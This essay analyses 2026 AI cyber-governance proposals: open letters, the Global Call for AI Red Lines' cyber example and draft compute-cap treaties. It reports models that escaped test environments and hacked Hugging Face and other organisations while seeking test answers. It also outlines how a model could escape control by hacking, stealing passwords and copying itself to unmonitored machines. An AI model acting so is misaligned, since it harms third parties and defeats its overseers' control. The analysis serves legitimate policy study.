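In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models, including one not yet public, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. No one had told them to attack anybody; they were looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, beginning as early as April. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, describes both cases and says the damage appears to have been limited. AI models were therefore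 already carrying out autonomous attacks when the London signatories met, though nobody seems to have noticed, and the signatories had treated such attacks mostly as a future problem.

On 13 October, scientists responded with *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The letter lists 420 signatories, including Bengio, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and many security specialists. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it, said the drafters had talked with people in both AI and security because models "breaking containment during testing was a concern" (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

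The signatories said the incidents could be failures of alignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developers didn't intend, or "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better procedures would have prevented. They accepted both readings and asked for work on both problems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). His disagreement with the signatories over this letter is smaller than it sounds, because they mostly asked for better engineering.

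The scientists first recommend that organisations developing, deploying or testing "cyber-capable" models adopt strong containment immediately and "initially default to airgapping", which means keeping the model on computers with no connection to the internet. In July the OpenAI models had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet from their test environment. A more capable model may find more serious flaws in a software barrier, but disconnecting the computers removes the usual route out.

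This is also a capability condition, because it applies to models based on what they can do. But the letter doesn't define "cyber-capable", and by late 2026 the description could have fitted almost any leading general-purpose model. Customers reach most AI models over the internet, so a strict reading of "deploying" would take a large part of the industry's products off the market. The signatories can't have meant quite that, because they also discussed how to limit the actions of connected models. They wanted a connected model's freedom to depend on how well anyone can predict its behaviour, and at present nobody can predict it very well.

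Their second recommendation is an international body to standardise methods that are safe enough to allow more access than an air gap does, and to record containment failures. The third is that organisations must report such failures to the body, which would eventually publish them so that researchers could learn from them and hold developers to account. The letter mentions no power to fine a company, license a model or stop a training run, but press reports made the body sound more powerful. The Reuters headline has it enforcing safety standards, and Riehl calls it a regulator.

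A developer could follow every recommendation and keep training. An air gap limits where a model can act, so it is closer to a restriction on use than to a halt, and a company can still use disconnected computers to train a model with dangerous hacking abilities. The Center for AI Safety had gone further in its newsletter, arguing that robust containment would take years to build, that AI was improving much faster than computer security, and that more escapes were likely unless developers deliberately slowed down. An air gap addresses part of this argument, because disconnecting computers doesn't take years, but it doesn't help once the developer reconnects the model to do useful work.

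On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the summer's best-known request for a means of slowing AI development, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were worried about AI systems that conduct AI research without humans and improve too fast for anyone to oversee, and did not make hacking a condition for slowing down. They mostly wanted the option of a pause later rather than an immediate stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

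### The companies' letter

Between the two scientists' texts, on 27 August, more than 100 companies and other organisations published a letter of their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all signed it. Its forecast is close to the one from London, with attacks becoming "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months and hospitals and water plants at risk. The remedy is very different. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* sets out tasks for four groups:

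- Every organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses and treat the job as urgently as a live incident.
- Security companies should test their defences against the best AI models and help infrastructure operators install new tools.
- Governments should pay for cyber defence where essential services can't afford it, share intelligence, and speed up programmes that give trusted defenders access to capable models.
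- The leading AI companies should provide "responsible model access", funding, training and practical support.

The companies' letter includes no capability threshold, release delay or halt. The companies kept the half of the London proposal that gave defenders early access, but left out the delay that would have put defenders ahead of everyone else. The letter's word "responsible" might cover holding a model back, as Anthropic had done in April, but a signatory could equally read it as permission to sell the model with some monitoring. The companies also wrote that the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive", whereas the London signatories had called it a common threat.

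Commercial interest is an obvious explanation, since many of the signatories sell AI models or security products and the letter recommends that people use more of both. A company could also sincerely believe that attackers will get these abilities from somebody else's model whatever it does, so it makes sense to equip defenders quickly. Axios noted that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments.

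Security practitioners doubted that access would be enough even for defence. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) collected reactions from the security research firm's advisers. Wolfgang Goerlich noted that none of the 116 signatories was a hospital or water utility. Summer Craze Fowler said that access to the best models won't help an operator whose staff don't know what to do with them, and asked who at a local water company would build the necessary controls. Her objection also applies to the London plan, because a water company that can't use its early access to find and repair flaws would be about as exposed after a four-month delay as before it.

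## What does the Global Call for AI Red Lines say about cyberattacks?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree that AI needs some absolute prohibitions and leaves them to decide which, whereas the scientists who met in London and those who wrote in October asked for particular measures. Signing it therefore did not commit anyone to a red line on hacking. The campaign's website lists one as an example, but it prohibits only uncontrolled release. A developer could train a model capable of attacking a power grid and still comply if it controlled the release.

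### A campaign without a list

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Call on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting for the organisation's 80th anniversary. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society organised it with CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group, according to the launch press release, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed.

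All four founders of IDAIS signed the Global Call. So did some senior people at the companies that a red line would bind, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which is less than 200 words long, doesn't mention cyberattacks. It warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The closest phrase is "national and international security concerns", which could cover hacking and almost any other defence concern. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The Paris declaration of November 2026 is at best a partial answer to that request, since it doesn't define a red line on hacking.

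Such an agreement could still cover hacking indirectly. The signatories want the red lines to build on "voluntary corporate commitments", some of which include cyber thresholds. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, later explained that one way to carry out the Call would be to harmonise the levels of risk that companies already treat as unacceptable. Non-specialists who read the text in September 2025, such as former presidents, probably didn't have company cyber policies like OpenAI's in mind.

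Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council about the Call a few days after its launch, and Segerie reported that almost every Council member favoured regulating AI or setting red lines. Segerie quoted the UN Secretary-General, China and France on autonomous weapons, and the United States on enforcing the ban on biological weapons. None of the remarks he quoted was about hacking, but he may have left out others that were.

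### The cyber example of 2025

In October 2025 the organisers listed eight examples of red lines in the FAQ on the campaign's website, four under "AI uses" and four under "AI behaviors". The cyber example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure".

The Global Call's organisers warn that the answers on the page may not reflect every signatory's views, and that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions together. The cyber example therefore shows only what the organisers thought could win wide agreement, not what the 300 prominent signatories want.

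The Global Call's red line on cyberattacks is a use condition, because it is crossed only when somebody releases the agent. The words "capable of" add a test of ability, which an agent can meet without having attacked anything.

The Global Call's example depends on the target of the attack, whereas the Beijing line depended on serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A model that could rob thousands of small shops without human direction, causing serious total losses, would cross the Beijing line. If it could not stop a power station, its developer could still publish it freely under the Global Call's example. However, the example doesn't require an attack to be autonomous. The word "agents" suggests systems that act largely by themselves, but an agent that needs a criminal's help at a few points could still count.

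"Uncontrolled" is the hardest word to interpret. It could describe a release with no limits on who gets the system or what they do with it. Under that meaning, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview would comply, but publishing the same model for anyone to download would not. The word could also describe an escape. OpenAI's models were out of control when they broke out of a test environment in July 2026, but nobody had released them in the ordinary sense. The first meaning is more natural, but it doesn't cover escapes.

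### The longer version of 2026

By 27 July 2026 the organisers had added a sentence to the example. The Global Call now specified that the prohibition "includes at minimum" the following:

- AI-assisted "mass social engineering", which means tricking large numbers of people, in this case into giving away passwords and other login details, with attacks that novices could carry out.
- Autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure that cover the "full kill-chain", meaning every step from scouting the target to doing the damage.
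- Finding and exploiting zero-days at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles", so that attackers gain new ways in faster than defenders can close them.

This item mentions novices, so it covers uplift, which the Beijing cyber line left out, but only uplift in stealing login details. It would not cover a gang that used one working exploit from a model to rob a payment company. The item on zero-days would cover that case only if the model could keep producing exploits faster than anyone could fix the flaws.

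The social engineering item also fits badly with the sentence it is meant to explain, because stealing a pensioner's email password has nothing to do with critical infrastructure. The item sets a low threshold, since a model that writes fluent, personal messages in bulk already gives a novice much of what such a fraud requires. Read broadly, it would forbid the uncontrolled release of models that anyone could already download before the campaign began. The organisers presumably meant something more dangerous, but "at scale" is the only measure they gave.

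Requiring a "hardened" target has the opposite effect. A model that can shut down a small water company that uses weak passwords meets the original wording, "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", but none of the additions. The additions are only a minimum, so the original sentence should still apply, but a developer's lawyer would surely argue that they show how serious an attack has to be.

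The zero-day item is the most interesting because it compares how well a model finds flaws with how quickly software makers fix them. The same model could cross the line in January and no longer cross it in June because software makers had learned to fix flaws faster. This makes sense as a measure of danger, since a flaw matters less if it is fixed before an attacker can use it. But it would be awkward to enforce, because a laboratory can count the flaws that a model finds but would need data from hundreds of software makers to know how quickly they fix them.

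Mythos Preview would probably have met this part of the example when Anthropic announced it, since software makers had fixed hardly any of the flaws it had found. Anthropic would still have complied, because it controlled the release.

The added sentence doesn't make clear what it prohibits. The original sentence is about releasing agents, but the additions are kinds of attack. They most likely describe what an agent must be able to do before its release needs to be controlled. They could also be read as a ban on the attacks themselves, regardless of who carries them out or how they got the tool. In that case, the example would mostly ban acts that are already illegal.

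The site still had the short version on 22 October 2025, so the organisers changed it between then and 27 July 2026. The longer version was unchanged on 30 July. The organisers probably revised the page in the spring or early summer, because elsewhere on it they cite a March 2026 report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and describe a UN meeting in July as upcoming, but they could have rewritten the cyber example earlier.

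Participants at the December 2025 Athens Roundtable raised the idea behind the zero-day item before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. The Future Society designed the roundtable's closed sessions to build on the Call.

The cyber example is the only one of the original eight that the organisers expanded. They left the other seven as they were in 2025 and added new examples on children's safety and mass persuasion. They also report that offensive cyber capabilities came up at all six workshops they had held since the launch, alongside five other subjects that included loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. They say the subjects "surfaced independently", which overstates the independence, because the same campaign convened the workshops and had already published a list that included cyber. The workshops do show that hacking was a standard topic by 2026 among people who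 work specifically on red lines.

### Which examples would stop training

The examples listed under "AI behaviors" use different verbs, and the choice of verb determines when a developer has to stop.

| Example | What it would prohibit | Could a developer still train the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | "uncontrolled release" | Yes, and it could release the model under controls |
| Weapons of mass destruction | "deployment" | Yes, but it could not deploy the model |
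| Copying or significantly improving itself without human authorisation | "development and deployment" | No |
| A system that people can't shut down at once if they lose control of it | "development" | No |

Neither the cyber example nor the weapons example would halt training, but the weapons example is stricter. A company that gives a model to forty vetted customers has deployed it, so it would break the weapons rule if the model could help people make a nerve agent. The company could give the same customers a model able to attack power stations, because the cyber example covers only uncontrolled release, and this release would probably not count as uncontrolled. The weapons example also requires less ability, since the model only has to "facilitate" the development of weapons.

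Only the examples about losing control of an AI system would ban developing it. A plausible reason is that criminals have to get hold of a model before they can misuse it, so limiting its release protects the public. But a model that copies itself or can't be shut down is dangerous to its own developer, perhaps before training has finished, so a ban on release would come too late.

This reasoning puts hacking in only one of the two groups where it belongs. The models that entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so during testing, before any criminal could misuse them. A model needs hacking skill to get out of a closed test environment, so the skill that makes it useful to a thief also makes it harder to contain. A drafter who accounted for this would want conditions on both development and release.

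The cyber example mentions only release, but that wording may not be deliberate. Elsewhere on the same page, the organisers describe red lines in general as prohibitions on "the development, deployment, and use" of dangerous systems, and no one has explained the difference. They may have borrowed the wording of their examples from several sources, since they credit the self-replication example to Chinese and American scientists and the shutdown example to the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018. One cyber condition on the page would stop development, but it is a quotation from OpenAI's safety policy, which the organisers cite as a sign that companies have begun to put red lines into practice.

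Summaries of the list can lose these differences. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, Wang describes the examples as "preventing the release" of systems that can disrupt critical infrastructure, help make weapons of mass destruction or improve themselves without permission. His version makes the cyber example stricter, because it drops the word "uncontrolled", and the self-improvement example weaker, because it replaces a ban on development with a ban on release.

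### A malicious use among the behaviours

The organisers titled the cyber example "Cyber malicious use" but placed it under AI behaviours instead of AI uses. This could be a slip, but the category affects who must comply. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the companion essay to the Call, assigns red lines on use to whoever deploys or operates a system, and red lines on behaviour to the developer who designs it.

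The cyber example restricts the developer's decision to release an agent, so it doesn't fit the definition of either a behavioural or a use red line well. It doesn't require the agent to refuse to attack a hospital, or forbid anyone to use the agent for that purpose. A behavioural red line would be something like "AI systems must never attack critical infrastructure, whoever asks them to", and a use red line would be something like "nobody may use AI to attack critical infrastructure".

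The behavioural version would be far more demanding than the release version. The companion essay concedes that, for many current language models, developers "probably" can't prove that a system won't cross such a line, partly because people keep finding ways around a model's refusals. If regulators required that proof, they would have to keep most of today's leading models off the market until someone found a better way of building them. The release version depends only on whether the model is dangerous and whether its release is controlled, so a company can comply with it now.

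### The World Economic Forum's version

A cyber red line defined purely by AI behaviour already existed when the campaign began. In March 2025 the World Economic Forum published an article by members of its council on the future of AI, including Russell, that lists nine possible red lines. One is "No breaking into computer systems". The members' reasons were that break-ins violate property rights, threaten privacy and national security, and undermine human control.

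An AI system crosses this line whenever it breaks in without permission, however much or little harm it does. Guessing the password to a stranger's holiday photos counts, and so does hacking an airport and shutting it down. It doesn't matter whether a person ordered the break-in, whether the system was on sale or still in testing, or how skilled it was. The Hugging Face incident would have crossed this line as soon as the models entered without permission, but it is doubtful whether they did anything forbidden under the Global Call's example.

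A test that ignores harm is easier to apply. An investigator needs to know whether the AI system gained access and whether it had permission, and can usually find out both. Nobody has to estimate the damage from an attack or decide whether a regional clinic counts as critical infrastructure.

The council members proposed three criteria for a good red line, and their line on hacking meets some better than others. The behaviour should be well defined and measurable, which a break-in mostly is. Violations should be severe and obviously unacceptable, which hacking into someone's holiday photos is not. Red lines should also apply in the same way everywhere, but spy agencies routinely break into foreign computers with their own governments' authorisation. The members allowed for a possible military exception to their line on physical attacks but wrote nothing similar for hacking.

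They were less satisfied with their line on weapons of mass destruction. They pointed out that whether a system has given effective advice on making such a weapon depends on what the user intends and already knows. They cited this line, along with those on defamation and discrimination, as an example of one that is hard to define clearly, but did not raise the same difficulty about break-ins. So clarity can't be the only reason drafters might prefer a weapons line to a cyber line.

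The members discussed licensing and certification before a system goes into use, automatic shutdown when monitoring detects a violation, and fines afterwards, but they didn't propose interrupting training. They also stressed that listing a line did not mean they were advocating it as a regulation. The Global Call has much the same disclaimer. The Beijing signatories, by contrast, meant their cyber line as a red line, despite its gaps.

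### Why the organisers left the lines open

Segerie, answering critics online in the weeks after the launch, wrote that putting a specific red line into the signed text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team could not agree on wordings, and he thought some of the candidates would have done more harm than good. In his view, the exact wording should be negotiated.

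The organisers had made a similar choice in leaving out the word "extinction". They wanted the broadest possible coalition, and according to Segerie, most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed a text centred on extinction. They succeeded in building a broad coalition, and Segerie counted 300 mentions in the media.

His other, more principled argument was that a treaty doesn't need to contain the technical definitions. Governments could agree on the prohibition, and a technical body could define the tests and update them as the science changed. This suits hacking because the speed at which defenders repair flaws can change within months, and nobody wants to renegotiate a treaty each time. But it also postpones the most important decision, which is what the ban covers. A government that signs a ban on "cyberoffensive agents" without knowing how the technical body will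 define them could later discover that the ban covers its own security industry's tools, or that it covers nothing at all.

### The critics

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was glad that the campaign existed but complained that its lines did not look "very red" to him, because none was bright and clear. His comment appears on Segerie's page of short posts, *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*. He argued that everyone would like a clear line and that the central question is where to draw it. His example was a demand by the UN Secretary-General, not the campaign, that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Current systems already lower them slightly, he said, so taking the demand literally would mean banning AI development immediately.

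Segerie referred Habryka to the examples on the website, but Habryka was still dissatisfied. They looked to him like ordinary subjects for regulation, and he made up some deliberately terrible red lines in the same style, including a ban on AI systems that threaten a substantial share of people's jobs. He thought signatories might later quarrel because each had imagined a different list.

Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* also complained that the campaign had left the details to governments, which it called "kinda the hard part". Its summary of the campaign's examples mentions nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that nobody can switch off, but not hacking.

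Segerie replied that a threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary. Safety rules for aircraft and nuclear plants set a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, and he didn't mind whether the figure had one zero more or less: "I care that there is a threshold." This is a good answer to the objection that AI has no natural line to draw, but it works less well for hacking than for aircraft. Engineers have decades of data on how often aircraft parts fail, while nobody has comparable data on how often a given model would lead to a blackout. The reply also doesn't resolve Habryka's other point, because a signatory can't know what an arbitrary threshold will be until somebody picks it.

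The longer cyber wording of 2026 partly addresses the criticism. It specifies kinds of attack that drafters can debate, and outsiders can see why one model might qualify and another might not. But "at scale", "hardened" and "systematically" still need numerical thresholds.

### Too early or too late

The organisers worry about drawing a line too early as well as too vaguely. In a research agenda that CeSIA wrote after the launch, they recalled that OpenAI had been afraid to publish GPT-2, a 2019 language model that now looks very weak. They considered that caution reasonable at the time, but thought a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. Raising the alarm over something harmless makes it harder for a campaign to get attention for the next danger.

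They also argued that a useful red line has to come before the point of no return, and that people might pass that point without noticing. To help with both problems, their agenda included comparing the benefits and drawbacks of different lines, drafting treaty language, modelling the risks better so that thresholds depend less on guesswork, and building a public tracker of how close models are to each line. They suggested starting by combining the thresholds that companies had already published. The first two they picked were OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, so hacking was not among the first candidates.

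For cyberattacks, there turned out to be little time between when it was too early to set a red line and when it was too late. In September 2025, a proposal to restrict any model that reliably turns software flaws into working exploits could have seemed premature. Less than seven months later, Anthropic had such a model and was deciding for itself who should have access to it.

By the second half of 2026, Segerie had become less patient. After the OpenAI break-ins, he posted that it was time to set out the red lines more clearly, along with "the specifications to lift a pause". OpenAI had already paused part of its training, and he expected it to resume after only mild improvements to its safeguards unless somebody else set the terms. He also urged Anthropic, which had found break-ins by its own models, to announce a pause, even a symbolic week-long one. He was asking for a training halt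 after models had hacked into other organisations' systems, which is more than his own campaign's cyber example would require.

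## Do draft AI treaties halt training because of cyber capability?

Segerie wanted a training halt with written terms for lifting it, which a treaty could provide. Three complete draft treaties would ban the largest training runs because of their size, but none sets a level of hacking skill at which a developer must stop. Two of the drafts give inspectors a general power to pause smaller runs over "worrisome" capabilities, which could include hacking. Both would also let states hack anyone who breaks the rules.

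All three drafts rely on a compute cap, a legal limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. Drafters count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model takes so many that drafters write the limits as powers of ten. All three drafts include the figure 10^24, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

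### The 2023 compute-cap treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Article II would require states to prohibit anyone, including their own armies, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using an AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards.

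Miotti's draft treaty doesn't contain the word "cyber". The preamble mentions uncontrolled AI systems and human misuse as dangers, but no particular kind of misuse. The closest the treaty comes to mentioning hacking is "information security requirements" for developers, in a list of example safeguards. The list also includes "predictions of dangerous capabilities", so a regulator could ask a developer to predict its model's hacking skill, but the treaty doesn't specify what should happen if the prediction is alarming.

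Two provisions leave room for a cyber condition. Article II also bans "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", whatever their size, and the treaty defines as dangerous any system that poses "severe global or national security risks". A government could argue that a model able to black out a country belongs in this category, but it would have to persuade the other governments, because the treaty leaves disputes to negotiation. Article XI lets any state add its own rules based on "the presence of certain dangerous capabilities". A state could therefore adopt a cyber condition in its own law, but this would not bind other states.

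States would review the cap in Geneva at least once a year. An international agency, which they would still have to negotiate, would adjust it. Miotti expects the cap to fall because better algorithms will let developers build dangerous systems with less computation. The agency could lift the cap only with compelling evidence that human-level AI and superintelligence can be built and deployed safely.

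### The two MIRI drafts

People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote two later drafts. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's governance researchers published the other draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025.

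The training limits are the same in both:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if the run modifies a model that already exists | Banned |
| Between 10^22 FLOP and the relevant ban | The developer must report the run in advance, and inspectors may monitor it |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

The drafts differ mainly in who is in charge. The book's draft creates an international agency under a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A developer may start a monitored run if the agency hasn't replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline. Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge, at least at first. Under their draft, a monitored run can't start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing.

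In both versions, the head of the technical staff may change the caps immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, which requires a majority in the book's version and agreement between the United States and China in the other.

Cyber capability has several possible roles in a treaty, and the drafts use only some of them:

| Role | Miotti | The book's draft | Scher and colleagues |
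|---|---|---|---|
| Reason in the preamble | No | No | No |
| Named trigger for stopping training | No | No, but "worrisome" capabilities can pause a run | No, but "worrisome" capabilities can pause a run |
| Restricted research | The treaty restricts no research | Not on the list | Not on the list, but a general clause might cover some of it |
| Security duty | On developers, as an example | On the agency | On the technical staff |
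| Means of checking compliance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Means of stopping a violator | No | Yes | Yes |

In the report that presents their agreement, Scher and colleagues mention cyberattacks as a reason for a halt, but the agreement itself does not. They list wide-scale cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the ways people could misuse AI. They think humanity could probably survive such catastrophes but might not survive an AI takeover, so the agreement's preamble is only about extinction.

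They also cite hacking to answer the objection that the world should build better defences instead of stopping. They reply that it may eventually be possible to protect all critical infrastructure, but AI systems will probably be able to attack it before defenders have finished. The London scientists used much the same reasoning in 2026 to ask for a delay in releasing models.

### The power to pause a run

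Article IV of both MIRI drafts comes closest to a cyber trigger. If monitoring of a training run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical staff can order a pause until they consider it safe to continue. They can also pause a whole class of runs.

The draft legal text would let inspectors halt training because of what a model can do, a kind of halt also found in the Venice plan. For example, inspectors might ask for a saved copy of a model halfway through a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If they found that it could break into a practice copy of a bank's network without help, they could stop the run that afternoon.

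Still, it is a weak cyber condition. "Worrisome" is no more precise than the "worrying capabilities" in the 2024 *Science* paper, so one inspector might pause a run because the model finds software flaws while another waits for a full autonomous attack. The staff "can" order a pause but don't have to. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each veto any decision by the technical staff, so each could protect its own developers from a pause. For example, China could block an American run from starting, but if the model proved highly capable at hacking a month into the run, the United States could veto a pause.

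The pause clause also doesn't apply to the models most likely to raise concerns about hacking now. Both MIRI drafts let people keep using existing models, so a model like Claude Mythos Preview could keep running after the treaty took effect if the chips were in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using models that have been publicly downloadable, and try only to prevent large modifications to them.

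Small modifications remain legal. A criminal group could download a capable model and train it further on examples of working exploits without having to report it, as long as the extra training took less than 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could do that much training in roughly a week.

A purpose-built hacking system might also escape the research restrictions. The agreement by Scher and colleagues says research on a specific application is "permitted and encouraged" if it doesn't advance general intelligence. A small model that does nothing except break into networks fits that wording, although Scher and colleagues surely didn't have hacking in mind, since their examples are things like drug discovery and climate modelling.

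Miotti's earlier treaty is much stricter, since it bans possessing and using systems above the cap as well as training them. It would almost certainly outlaw the 2026 models most capable of hacking, because DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model from 2024, already took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Defenders would lose access to these models as well as attackers. The ban on possession would be hard to enforce, because many people have already downloaded models above the cap.

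### Hacking as enforcement

The MIRI drafts are much more explicit about cyber operations by governments. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the rules may take "Protective Actions", including "cyber operations to sabotage AI development". It may also seize chips or attack a data centre. Except in an emergency, it should try sanctions and diplomacy first. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must explain it publicly and stop once the threat is gone.

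The drafters use Stuxnet as their precedent. This program, reportedly developed by the United States and Israel together, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Article XII does not prohibit a state from using an AI system to write a similar program.

States could also use hacking to check on each other. Both drafts let them use "national technical means", an arms-control term for satellites and other intelligence methods, and the definition includes "cyber" capabilities. Each state promises not to interfere with the others' use of these means. Under a literal reading, a government might break the treaty by blocking a foreign intrusion into one of its data centres. The drafts require these methods to be consistent with international law, but the law on computer espionage is unsettled.

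This makes it hard to combine the MIRI drafts with the Beijing red line, which rules out AI systems capable of serious autonomous cyberattacks, even for governments. A state that expects to sabotage a rival's data centre has good reason to want such a system. Drafters who wanted both rules would have to exempt enforcement from the red line, allow only human hackers to carry out the sabotage, or stop applying the red line to states.

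Scher and colleagues include one limit on governments' cyberattacks in an appendix, as part of a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, for how the world might reach the agreement. As a first step, the United States and China would declare a "No First Use" policy for AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems. Negotiations on training caps would come two stages later.

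The pledge restricts only use, so either country could train and keep an AI system able to shut down the other's power grid. Because it covers only "first use", each could also use such a system to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the agreement for general readers, describes the same pledge as a commitment "not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks against critical infrastructure". That version would also rule out retaliation. Neither version binds criminals or is tied to any limit on training.

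It is also unclear how the pledge would fit with Article XII. A data centre may share a substation with the surrounding town, so an attack on its electricity supply could be both a legitimate Protective Action and a forbidden attack on a power grid. The drafters ask states to minimise harm to essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves the attacker to decide what is practical.

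### Hacking as a route to escape

MIRI's main fear is an AI system that escapes human control, and hacking would be an obvious way for one to do it. Suppose a model in testing pursues a goal that its developer didn't intend. To get beyond the developer's reach, it has to break out of the test environment, obtain passwords for other machines, copy itself to unmonitored computers, and avoid discovery there. A model that is bad at hacking would probably fail at the first step. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got past that step, though they were trying to get test answers, not to escape.

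Neither MIRI draft mentions this route. The pause clause would probably cover an attempted escape, since it refers to "behaviors" as well as capabilities, but only if the inspectors noticed the attempt and the model was in a monitored run. A cyber trigger would let inspectors act on the ability before the model tried to escape.

Hacking skill also threatens the treaty's verification system. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and possibly devices inside the chips to check that nobody is running a forbidden training job. Scher and colleagues admit that current technology probably has vulnerabilities that could let a chip's owner get around remote monitoring, which is partly why they want inspectors on site. A model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities would help a government that wanted to cheat, and could help an AI system trying to get more computing power than its operators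 had given it.

The drafts could have restricted research on offensive cyber capability. Article VIII restricts research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run across many small sites. In the version by Scher and colleagues, it opens with a general clause covering research likely to "undermine verification", so building an AI system that defeats chip monitors would arguably need permission. The book's draft has a closed list of restricted topics that doesn't include hacking, though the technical staff could add it with the council's approval.

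### The case for counting calculations

The MIRI drafters, Scher and colleagues, would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do. Because nobody can confidently predict that before training, they use a cap on compute as a substitute.

Calculation can be estimated in advance from the number of chips, their speed, and how long they will run. Take the 16 H100 chips again. At the low numerical precision that suits AI training, each can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run job uses perhaps half of that:

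16 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

Reaching 10^22 FLOP at this rate takes about 625,000 seconds, or just over a week. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years, but would take less than two weeks with a thousand chips. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has can therefore work out the largest model it could train by a given date, without seeing its code.

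There is no equivalent calculation for hacking. Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general improvements, so an inspector who read the plans for its training run would have seen a large language model much like the previous one.

Chips are also fairly easy to find, whereas a model's hacking skill has no physical signs to look for. Miotti and Wasil (2023) pointed out in *Taking control* that advanced AI development needs very large quantities of specialised hardware and few data centres were powerful enough for it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a site with as few as 10,000 H100s because of its size and electricity use.

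Numerical limits also leave less room for dispute. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which is easier to apply than a ban on "excessively destructive" tests would have been. But numerical limits still need careful drafting. Miotti counts only 32-bit operations, a fairly precise kind of arithmetic, while developers now do much of their training with less precise numbers, so a company could claim that most of its calculations don't count. The MIRI drafts prevent this by counting either the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

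Probably the best argument for a cap is that it stops a training run before the dangerous model exists, whereas a test can only find a skill the model already has. Once such a model exists, thieves may steal it and its owner may misuse it, so governments have to control how people run AI systems as well as how they train them. The MIRI drafters consider it much easier to tell whether someone is creating a new model than what an existing one is being used for.

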